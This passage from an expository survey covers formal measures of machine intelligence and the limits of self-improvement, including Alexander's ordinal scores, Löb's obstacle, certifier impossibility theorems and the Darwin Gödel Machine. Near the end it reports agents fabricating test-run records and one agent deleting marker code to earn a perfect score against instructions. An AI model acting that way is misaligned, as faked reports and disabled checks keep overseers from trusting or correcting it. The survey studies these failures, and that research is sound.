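It is less certain that the agent would learn. Perrier states a theorem that the agent's beliefs approach the true state of the environment, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t turns. The theorem assumes that the environment does not change too erratically, that the measurements are informative enough to tell its states apart, that its complexity is finite, and that the combined weight of its rivals is limited. Perrier offers only a sketch of a proof and describes the question as open. The sketch bounds the total error over t turns,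 so the average error per turn is small, but it doesn't establish that the error on turn t is small.

Perrier also argues that the ordinary mixture of environments can't account for entanglement, since no classical theory with hidden variables reproduces its statistics. But this rules out only *local* theories, in which a measurement in one place can't depend on what happens at the same moment in another, and AIXI's environments don't have to be local. AIXI's mixture already includes a program that simulates a whole quantum system, as in the section on quantum computers, and gives the right probabilities for every measurement the agent might make.

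The quantum agent's advantage would therefore be in speed and memory. Perrier also leaves open how large it would be. It could be large in an environment that sends photons through a complicated optical network, because ordinary computers probably need exponential time to predict where the photons come out. Perrier expects an ordinary agent to do almost as well in environments with little entanglement.

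## Alexander's measure by ordinal numbers, and whether a machine can design its superior

Universal intelligence has a maximum, so a system that keeps improving must eventually gain less and less on that scale. Samuel Alexander, a logician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, proposed a scale with no maximum in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019). Its scores are computable ordinals, numbers that extend counting past infinity. He used the scale to argue that a machine working alone can't design a more intelligent one if it knows its successor's code and knows that the successor makes no false claims.

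### Programs that print programs

The ordinals begin with all the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then ω·2. Alexander builds ordinals from programs that print only other programs. A program is a *notation* if everything it prints is a notation, and its ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

The program `End` stops without printing anything, so it cannot break the rule about what a program prints, and it is a notation for 0. `Print('End')` prints that program, so its ordinal is 1. Reaching ω requires a loop that starts with the text `End` and forever repeats two steps, printing the current text and then wrapping it in a `Print` instruction.

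| What the program does | Ordinals of the programs it prints | Its own ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| stops at once | none | 0 |
| prints `End` | 0 | 1 |
| runs the loop, starting from `End` | 0, 1, 2, ... | ω |
| prints the program for ω | ω | ω + 1 |
| runs the loop, starting from the program for ω | ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, ... | ω·2 |
| runs the loop, starting from the program for ω·2 | ω·2, ω·2 + 1, ... | ω·3 |
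| prints the program for ω, puts it inside another copy of the loop, prints the result, and so on | ω, ω·2, ω·3, ... | ω² |

One can go on to ω³, ω^ω and ε₀, which is the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each jump requires someone to notice the pattern in the earlier programs and write a single program that produces them all. Alexander conjectures that every jump past all the earlier techniques takes strictly greater intelligence than the one before.

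Alexander's argument uses the fact that every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. For example, a sequence that starts at ω must next go to a particular whole number, such as a million, and there are only finitely many whole numbers below that.

No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself. Recognising notations is harder than every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy.

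### The least ordinal above everything an agent knows

Alexander's agents do nothing but list facts. He imagines an agent cut off from its senses in an empty room, with orders to spend eternity listing everything it knows about which programs are notations, what programs print, and what other agents would list in the same situation. The agent *knows* a fact if it would list it sooner or later. Alexander assumes that everything on the list is true, that the list includes all its own logical consequences, and that some program could generate it. The score of an agent X is then

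|X| = the least ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program that X knows to be a notation.

Every such agent has a computable ordinal as its score. The program that generates X's list can be changed so that it prints only the programs that X lists as notations. X is truthful, so all of these are notations. The changed program is therefore a notation too, and by definition its ordinal is |X|. No agent has the highest score, because another agent could know everything X knows and also know that this changed program is a notation.

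Alexander prefers ordinals to real numbers because they allow for cases such as a master agent that designs an endless series of sub-agents, each scoring at least one point above the last but all scoring below the master. If scores were real numbers, the sub-agents would eventually pass any score the master had. With ordinals, they can score 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master scores ω.

Logicians rank formal systems in a similar way. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using only elementary reasoning and the principle that any countdown from the ordinal ε₀ must end. Logicians therefore assign ε₀ to arithmetic. Walsh (2021) reports in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that logicians have not yet extended this method to full second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them. The usual axioms of set theory are stronger still, so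 nobody can yet work out the score of an agent that accepts them.

Alexander compares his score to an IQ, which ranks people even though intelligence probably has several dimensions. In a later paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he grants that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. Even that name would overstate what the score measures, because anyone can give a trivial program an enormous score by telling it that a particular program is a notation for an enormous ordinal. The trivial program needs no creativity to repeat this. Learning other mathematics may not raise the score at all. According to Walsh, the most common version of the logicians' ordinal stays the same when a system gains any true statement of arithmetic as an axiom. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true, an agent already competent with ordinals would probably not raise its score by learning this.

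### Theorem 1

Alexander says that an agent X *totally endorses* another agent Y if X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. His Theorem 1 is that X must then score higher than Y, provided X also knows the basic rule that a program is a notation if everything it prints is one.

1. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints every program Y would list as a notation.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation.
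3. By the basic rule, X knows that P is a notation.
4. The ordinal of P is the least one above everything that Y knows to be a notation, which is |Y|.
5. |X| is greater than the ordinal of every program that X knows to be a notation, including P. So |X| > |Y|.

To write P, X only has to paste Y's code into a simulator. X never has to run P, so the proof works even if simulating Y would take far too long.

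An agent can't totally endorse itself, because its score would then have to be greater than that same score. An agent that knows its own code therefore can't know that it is truthful, which William Reinhardt had already proved in 1985. For the same reason, an agent that prints an exact copy of itself can't know that the copy is truthful.

There is also no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their scores would form an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. This sets no fixed limit on the number of generations. An agent with score ω² could endorse one with score ω·1,000,000, which could endorse one with score ω·999,999, and so on.

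Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved much the same result for formal systems rather than agents. They ranked one system above another if it proves that the other is right about a certain class of statements. This class includes claims that an ordering has no endless descent. No descending sequence of systems goes on forever if the systems are right about such statements and have a certain minimum strength. For somewhat stronger systems, a system's rank equals the ordinal that logicians had already assigned to it. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) contains a short proof that there is no endless sequence, without using ordinals. If there were one, a consistent system could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

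Alexander's chains have to end because each designer guarantees that its successor's claims about ordinals are true. A weaker guarantee might not be enough. Walsh describes a looser ranking, in which one system is above another if the first's consistency implies the second's but not the reverse. That ranking contains endless descending sequences, though all the known examples are artificial.

### Alexander's argument against an intelligence explosion

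Alexander applies the theorem to Good's idea of machines that design better machines. A machine that designs another presumably knows its code. If it wants the new machine to be highly intelligent, it will also make sure that the new machine doesn't believe false mathematics. It therefore endorses its successor and has a higher score. Someone who rejects the score would still have to accept that such a sequence of designs can't continue forever. Alexander calls this evidence against an intelligence explosion, though he also puts it more cautiously, as showing that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". (He credits Good himself with foreshadowing the use of ordinals, in a note from 1969.)

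The argument leaves out time. Agents in the empty room have unlimited time, so thinking a million times faster does not change a successor's score. Alexander accepts this and writes that descendants may be faster and better at solving problems while their knowledge degenerates. He compares them to the hydra in a mathematical game, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies in the end.

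This concession covers most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Each generation of machines could design better chips and prove theorems sooner than the last, even as their scores fell from ω² to ω·1,000,000. The first machine's score counts everything it would ever work out, including everything the successors it endorses would list.

Real designers also rarely know that their successors are truthful. People improve language models by testing them, although every such model sometimes makes false statements. A designer might check ten thousand of its successor's claims, find no mistakes, and reasonably trust it. But the designer still wouldn't know, in Alexander's sense, that the successor is truthful, because it couldn't use that as a certain premise. The theorem then does not apply, and the successor's score may be higher or lower than the designer's.

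A machine can easily design a successor that scores higher on Alexander's measure. Suppose that X is truthful and knows its own code, and that it writes a new agent Y with all of X's knowledge, X's code, and the extra premise that everything X would list is true. The premise is correct, so Y is truthful. Y totally endorses X, so by Theorem 1 it has the higher score. However, X can't know that Y is truthful, because X's score would then have to be higher than Y's.

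### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Turing studied this kind of growth in the 1939 work that introduced oracles. His construction starts with a formal system T₀, such as ordinary arithmetic, and adds the statement that T₀ is consistent. The result, T₁, is stronger, since a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Adding the statement that T₁ is consistent gives T₂, and so on. T_ω contains everything in T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest, and T_(ω+1) adds the statement that T_ω is consistent.

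Writing that last statement in the language of arithmetic requires choosing a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs list the same axioms, and Turing proved that for any true Π₁ statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, some choice of program lets the system at stage ω + 1 prove it.

In a simplified form of the trick, a program lists the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, but before each one it checks whether the next even number is the sum of two primes. If it finds a counterexample, it adds the axiom 0 = 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this never happens, and the program lists only the ordinary axioms. Adding the statement that the listed system is consistent gives a new system that can prove Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would have made the listed system inconsistent.

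Nobody could learn the truth of the conjecture this way, because to trust the added statement, one would already have to know that the program never adds 0 = 1. Turing saw this and wrote, in a passage Walsh quotes, that his theorem "as usual is of no value".

Turing also conjectured that every true statement of arithmetic could be proved by a similar progression, which adds, for each statement, the principle that if the current system proves it, then it is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, explain that Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but proved that a stronger principle works. Feferman's principle covers all the whole numbers at once: for every number x, if the current system proves that x has a given property, then x has it. If the next system can prove that the current one proves the property separately for 0, 1, 2 and so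 on, this principle lets it conclude that every number has the property.

Feferman showed that a progression of length at most ω^(ω^(ω+1)) is enough to prove any true arithmetical statement. Pakhomov and colleagues found much shorter progressions, whose length depends on the statement's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. A length of ω + 1 is enough for a true Π₃ statement, and ω² + 1 for a true Π₅ statement. They proved that these bounds are essentially the best possible.

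This doesn't let a self-improving machine prove all the truths of arithmetic. Some progression proves each true statement, but no single progression that a program can generate proves even all the true Π₁ statements. Someone has to choose the right codes, and that choice can contain as much information as the theorem.

Turing hoped to measure how "deep" a theorem is by the ordinal needed to prove it, though he warned that this assumed more than was justified. He was right, because Feferman's theorem implies that with suitable codes even very hard theorems need only modest ordinals. Pakhomov and colleagues note that the ordinals do reflect a system's strength if one uses only natural codes, but according to Walsh nobody has a precise definition of "natural". Alexander's score avoids part of this problem, because a notation's ordinal depends only on what the programs print. But the score treats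 two programs that are notations for ω the same, even if it is trivial to prove that one is a notation for ω and as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture to show that the other is.

### Learning, secret code and the Knight–Darwin law

A successor may also learn things that its designer didn't know. Alexander replies that the successor has made only finitely many observations at any moment. We could tell the designer what they were, and the designer would then have the higher score again.

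But telling the designer changes what it knows. Suppose the successor hears from a mathematics professor that a certain program is a notation for ε₀, and believes it. The designer can know that the successor is still truthful only if it knows that the professor was right, so it has to learn the same fact. Alexander's reply shows that the updated designer would outrank the successor, but the original designer might not.

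The reply would be stronger if the designer knew in advance that its successor would remain truthful whatever it observed. The designer could then write a program that prints every notation the successor would accept after any possible series of observations, and so outrank every version of the successor. However, a successor that trusts professors can't meet this condition, since some possible professors are wrong. In Lu's theorem, a finite amount of outside data never changes a system's computability layer, but a single true sentence from outside can raise Alexander's score by any amount.

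Picking a successor at random helps a designer less. Alexander considers a designer that picks from several candidates. If it knows that the chosen one is truthful without knowing which one it chose, it must know that all of them are truthful, so it outranks them all. The theorem also covers a machine that modifies itself, with the old version as the designer and the new one as the successor.

Alexander allows that two machines might together design a third that outranks both. Each would write part of the new machine and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the new machine, but neither knows its full code, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The secrecy only removes the proof that the new machine must have a lower score; it doesn't make the machine more intelligent.

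Alexander compares this to a principle named after Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight, that no line of organisms can continue forever with only one parent in each generation. Even a plant that normally fertilises itself will occasionally cross with another, for example when a storm damages the part that shields its pollen. In Alexander's version, an endless line of truthful machines, each known to be truthful by its makers, must sometimes include a machine with more than one maker. He assumes that a machine working alone always knows the code of what it makes.

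If a single machine made both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from the parents' own, its score is higher than the child's. Two programs from the same maker therefore can't escape the limit just by hiding information from each other. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) also conclude that linking finitely many finite agents does not remove the limits on a fixed system. They want each version of a system to settle a question that its predecessor couldn't, and they propose a lasting external memory. But by Mahoney's bound, a memory containing only what a closed group of programs wrote would add almost no information.

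Alexander speculates that developers who want robust machines should build many different kinds, while those who worry about losing control should build few, or only one. Building only one machine would do little for safety, because it could still learn from people, become much faster, or build successors that it can't certify.

### Hibbard's prediction game

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, designed an open-ended scale based on what agents do rather than what they know. His *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) criticizes Legg and Hutter's measure for giving less credit for hard environments than for easy ones, and for counting the rewards that an agent misses while it is still learning.

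He replaced the environments with opponents in a game. In every round, a *predictor* and an *evader* each choose 0 or 1, knowing all the other's earlier choices but not the current one. The predictor wins if the choices match. It has learned to predict an evader if it wins every round from some point on.

In one version of the measure, both players are machines with a fixed number of internal states. A predictor's level is the largest number *m* such that it learns to predict every evader with at most *m* states. There are only four evaders with one state: one always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's previous choice, and one plays the opposite of it. Hibbard's method gives the predictor a list of these four candidates in that order. In each round, the predictor plays what the first remaining candidate would play, then crosses off every candidate whose move would have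 differed from the evader's.

Suppose that the evader is the one that plays the opposite, and that the predictor's "previous choice" before the first round counts as 0.

| Round | Predictor | Evader | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | always 1; opposite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | always 1; opposite |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | opposite |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | opposite |

The predictor needs at most one round to learn each of the other three evaders, so it wins every round from the fourth on. It reaches level 1 within three rounds, and Hibbard would give it the score (1, 3). It doesn't reach level 2, because an evader with two states can play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a sequence that isn't on the list.

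The same method works at every level, but the lists soon become impractically long. There are about 10^27 ways to specify an evader with ten states. No predictor with finitely many states reaches every level, since a large enough evader can simulate it and always play the opposite of what it predicts.

The second number in the score rewards fast learning, which Alexander's measure does not capture. But this number counts rounds rather than seconds, so a faster processor improves the score only if each round has a time limit.

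Hibbard's other version lets the players be Turing machines and limits the evaders' computing time. Each level allows running times that grow at least as fast as those of the level below. The limits come from a list of the *primitive recursive* functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. A predictor whose running time is primitive recursive has a finite level. But a predictor that may take much longer can pass every level, and the scale can't distinguish between two predictors that both do.

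Alexander suggests extending the scale with a *fast-growing hierarchy*, a series of functions numbered by ordinals. A common one begins with f₀(n) = n + 1, and each next function applies the previous one n times, starting from n. Thus f₁(3) = 6 and f₂(3) = 24, while f₃(3) has about 121 million digits. At ω, the rule is instead f_ω(n) = f_n(n), which eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. A predictor's score would then be an ordinal that shows how fast the evaders' running times can grow before the predictor fails. The later functions depend on which sequence of smaller ordinals is used to approach ordinals such as ω·2, so the choice of codes would matter here as well.

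On Hibbard's scale, a machine can easily design its superior and prove that it has done so. One short program can print a predictor that reaches level 1, then one that reaches level 2, and so on forever, and the same proof works for each. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because a predictor's level doesn't depend on any knowledge of ordinals. But each new predictor is better only because it has a longer list and more memory to store it, so this series is no more of an intelligence explosion than Mahoney's programs that print larger and larger numbers.

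## Whether a system can tell that a change is an improvement: from the Gödel machine to 2026

A program can prove that each of its successors beats the last on Hibbard's scale, because a longer list always makes a better predictor. Most real changes to a program have no such guarantee. A self-improving system therefore needs a *certifier*, a procedure that always finishes with a verdict on whether a proposed change is an improvement. A system with a poor certifier may reject helpful changes or adopt harmful ones.

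### The Gödel machine

The strictest policy is to accept a change only with a mathematical proof that it pays. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that follows this policy. It has an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm that controls a robot, and a searcher that looks for proofs. It also contains axioms about its hardware, its own starting code, its environment and the rewards it can earn. Its *utility* is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine works as follows:

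1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something in the machine's memory, so they can't write an invalid proof.
2. Such a program can also put forward a candidate, a piece of code that would rewrite the machine.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof states that running the candidate at a certain moment has higher utility than leaving the machine as it is.
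4. If it does, the machine runs the candidate at that moment. The candidate may replace any of the software, including the searcher.

The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time proportional to a probability fixed in advance. A program with a probability of one in a thousand that needs a million steps will finish after a few billion steps of the search at most. Hutter's fastest algorithm also searches for proofs, but it cannot replace its own searcher.

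Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", by which he means that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. If the machine is left unchanged, the search continues, so the utility of leaving it unchanged already includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. A proof that a rewrite has higher utility than leaving the machine unchanged therefore also shows that it has higher utility than waiting.

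Despite its name, the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's present search would find, not with every possible program. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If an axiom about the machine's hardware were consistent with the others but false, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement.

Some proofs would be easy. Suppose the machine starts with a solver that needs an enormous set-up phase before its first useful action, and the machine's axioms imply that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward. A short proof then shows that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever.

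The drawback of this design is that the machine ignores every improvement whose value it can't prove. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements about its utility may have no proof from its axioms, and it won't have time to find many of the proofs that do exist. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But engineers regularly adopt changes without a proof because a trial went well.

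A Gödel machine could do something similar, because its axioms include probability theory and it can use recorded test results in a proof. It would then have to prove only that a change raises its *expected* reward, given those results. Its axioms would have to specify in advance how much each result should count. As Hegelich and colleagues point out, the machine can replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from them, so it may have no way to correct a bad starting assumption.

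### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Replacing the searcher is harder to justify than replacing the solver. The new searcher will make rewrites of its own, and the old one must prove that the results will be good without knowing what those rewrites are. If both reason in the same formal system L, the old searcher needs the principle that whatever L proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that L can't supply it. His theorem holds for any statement S and any formal system L with enough arithmetic:

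If L proves "if L proves S, then S", then L proves S.

So L can prove "if L proves S, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. If L could prove that conditional for every statement S, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose L proves "if L proves S, then S", and add "not S" to L as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that L does not prove S. This is the same as proving its own consistency, because "not S" contradicts L only if L proves S. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so L proves S.

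Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for agents that build very similar agents, which then build others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent acts only when L proves the action safe, and wants to build a faster agent with the same rule. It knows that the new agent will take an action only if L proves it safe. To conclude that the action will actually be safe, it must trust L's proofs about actions it has not examined, and Löb's theorem prevents it from justifying that trust within L. The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if L proves that system sound, but each generation would then be weaker than the last, as in Alexander's chains of endorsement.

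Checking a successor's actions one by one does not work if the successor is more intelligent than the agent checking it. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

Too much trust causes a different problem, which *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button, and any day will do. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. Each later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

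Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle. In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares showed that some agents that rely on proofs can approve similar successors, provided they can prove a few simple facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) then showed that agents can prove these facts when the environment is a causal graph with a certain structure. A causal graph represents how some events influence others. A fixed limit on proof length also helps. For any statement S, L can in principle check every proof up to the limit and so establish that if S has a proof within the limit, S is true, though the check could take far longer than the machine's lifetime.

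A forum essay, *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, objects that anyone who reasons in L already believes, outside L, that L is reliable, and can extend this belief to another agent's proofs. This works for a proof the agent already has, which it could check anyway. But to approve a successor, the agent must use the belief as a premise about proofs that nobody has found yet. Adding this premise to L makes a stronger system, and the same obstacle arises for a successor that reasons in that system.

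A better way to avoid the obstacle is to reason probabilistically. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who do so, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent needs only a high probability that its successor is sound, but the remaining doubt can build up over generations. If each generation independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being sound, the chance that a thousand in a row are all sound is about 37 percent.

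### No certifier accepts exactly the improvements

A system could give up proofs and use some other automatic test, such as a set of benchmark tasks or a second AI model that reviews each change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic test is right about every change. They use a very simple score:

J(p) = 1 if program p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0.

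Program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). A certifier V takes the texts of p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the change from p to q. No certifier accepts every improvement and no other change (Theorem 1).

The proof relies on Kleene's recursion theorem. Let f be any program that turns one program text into another and always finishes. Then, by the theorem, some program e does exactly what the program f(e) does.

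To find e, let d(x) be the text of a program that runs x on x's own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Writing d(x) takes only simple editing, even if x would never stop. Let v be the program that turns any x into f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). Running e runs v on its own text, which produces the program f(d(v)), and then runs that program. Since d(v) is e, that program is f(e), so e does what f(e) does.

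Suppose that V accepts exactly the improvements. Choose a program p that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Let f(e) be a program that runs V on the change from p to e, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. By Kleene's theorem, some program q does what f(q) does.

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. Its score is 0, so V has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. Its score is 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

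V always finishes, so one of these must happen, and V fails either way. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does and is higher for some programs than for others, such as an agent's average reward in some environment.

A system may not need to judge every change if it can find one good change among those proposed. Moser and colleagues therefore considered a searcher that receives the code of a proposal generator. The searcher must return a proposal that improves on p if there is one, and otherwise report that there is none. This is also impossible. Suppose the generator proposes q once and then p forever. When run, q computes what the searcher would return for this generator, then outputs 0 if the answer is q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns q, q is not an improvement. If it doesn't, q was the only improvement proposed, and the searcher has missed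 it.

### Random, hidden and human certifiers

Letting the certifier toss coins doesn't help. Suppose a certifier always finishes, whatever the tosses, and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every change. An ordinary program could then work out the more probable verdict, as with the coin-tossing machines of the 1956 theorem. That program would be a perfect certifier, which Theorem 1 rules out.

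Keeping the certifier secret makes it harder for anyone to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time. Moser and colleagues point out that a system can learn to predict a hidden reviewer by asking it questions, noting which changes it accepts, or reading its comments.

They also argue that their theorems don't apply to a certifier that consults a person, because a person is not a computable procedure that always finishes. This is uncertain, because the theorems would apply if the person always gave an answer and an ordinary computer could in principle simulate them. People are useful as certifiers mainly because they have information the system lacks and the system can't simulate them in advance.

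### What the theorem means for ordinary updates

Theorem 1 is close to a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program does, then no program can always decide which programs have it. Once p is fixed, "improves on p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that their proof constructs a specific program that defeats the certifier. Textbooks often prove Rice's theorem by the same construction, so the new contributions are mainly the application to self-improvement and the results about search.

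Moser and colleagues stress that these are worst-case results. Every certifier fails on some change, but it may not fail often, or on any change that an engineer would propose. Many useful changes are easy to verify. If a program replaces a slow sorting method with merge sort, a short proof shows that the output stays the same.

Ordinary errors are often a bigger problem. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is a real improvement, and a test accepts all of these but also 5 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 100 improvements and 495 other changes, so only about one accepted change in six is an improvement. The proportion could be even lower if the system learns which flaws the test misses. The theorem is most relevant to such systems, because a program that does the opposite of its certifier's verdict is an extreme case of exploiting a test.

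A certifier can avoid false acceptances by accepting a change only if the proposal includes a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that any such certifier must miss infinitely many improvements. For example, let program p search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and output 1 if it finds one, and let program q output 1 immediately. Then q improves on p if and only if the conjecture is true, so the certifier can't accept q until somebody proves the conjecture.

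Keeping p for this reason would be absurd, since q can't be worse. Schmidhuber suggests a variant of his machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove is *not worse*, and this variant could adopt q at once. If the score is always 0 or 1, a procedure could even run each candidate and accept it as soon as it outputs 1. This procedure would accept every improvement and no change for the worse, but it would run forever on some of the other candidates, so it is not a certifier.

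Proofs may also be more practical if they cover less. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that changes a program makes to itself should carry proofs, which recent progress in software verification and language models could make easier to produce. For example, a proof might show that the changed program still never deletes a user's files. This would rule out one kind of harm, but it would not show that the change was an improvement.

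### Time limits and falling scores

The impossibility disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T. The system can then run a fixed number of proposals for T steps each and accept the first that scores higher than the current program. The generator also needs a time limit, or the search might wait forever for a proposal. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always finishes, accepts only changes that raise the limited score, and finds an improvement if one is among the proposals. A candidate can't defeat the search by running it and doing the opposite, because the search takes more than T steps and the candidate would run out of time.

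The guarantee applies only to the limited score. Lu's results on when an answer is final imply that no time limit calculated in advance can be long enough for every program. Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the limited score rises at every step. In a small example of theirs with six tasks, each new version of the program answers one more task quickly but gets one more wrong.

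| Version | Right, in time | Right, but too late | Wrong | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A certifier that uses the time limit accepts all three changes, although the program ends up solving half as many tasks as at the start. Nobody in the example is trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

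In this example, a program's true score can never be lower than its time-limited score, because every task it solves in time counts towards both. If a test sometimes marks wrong answers as right, the true score can be lower than the measured one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Existing systems that rewrite themselves use tests rather than proofs. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code, as Schmidhuber proposed, but judges the edits by benchmark scores. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) distinguishes agents of this kind from language models that only revise their answers or train on their own output.

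The machine begins with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests a change.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
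4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive.

The original agent solved 20 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests in Python projects. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents now had better editing tools and could compare several attempted solutions. Since the language model stayed the same, these gains came from the code around it.

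The SWE-bench scores came from at most 200 tasks, so chance alone could easily shift a score near 50 percent by three or four points. A gain of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the machine could not reliably detect whether a single small change had helped.

The archive was important because some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A certifier that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line. Progress was much weaker without the archive, when the system always built on the latest agent. It was also weaker when the agent making the changes stayed the same throughout.

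Some agents wrote records of test runs that had never taken place, and then treated the tests as passed. The researchers tried using the machine to fix this, with a score that depended on special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers found this by reading the agent's code. The agent could disable this part of the test because it was in code the agent was allowed to edit. This failure differs from the one in Theorem 1, where an agent runs its certifier and does the opposite.

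### The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues reported that an agent's benchmark score often poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore ranks an agent by the scores of all its descendants so far. An agent that scores 30 percent but whose descendants average 45 would rank above one that scores 40 percent but whose descendants average 38. Wang and colleagues reported better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine's with less computing time.

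This is closer to what Schmidhuber meant his proofs to establish, since the value of a rewrite includes everything it leads to. But the estimate relies on descendants that already exist, so it provides little information about a new agent, and it still depends on the benchmark.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, also lets the evaluators evolve. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of self-improving systems, it does this in separate periods to keep the standard reasonably stable. Harder or better evaluators could prevent agents from exploiting one fixed test for long. But the system then needs a way to tell whether a new evaluator is better than the old one, which is the original problem again.

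Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. They cite evidence that when language models criticise and revise their own answers, the answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback the revisions sometimes make them worse. They found no deployed system that had convincingly shown open-ended improvement in its own ability to improve.

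### Certifying general intelligence

A system might try to certify that it or its successor has general intelligence, which is a more ambitious claim than a better score. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of time and computing power. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it meets this definition. He therefore considers any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on such certificates ill-posed.

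The use of Rice's theorem is doubtful, because the theorem concerns programs that may run forever and Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. Suppose the tasks occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a certifier can simulate the agent's attempt at each task and mark the result, it can run the first ten tasks, which make up 99.9 percent of the total. This gives the agent's success rate to within 0.1 percentage points, and running more tasks narrows the margin further, so only agents extremely close to the pass mark remain in doubt.

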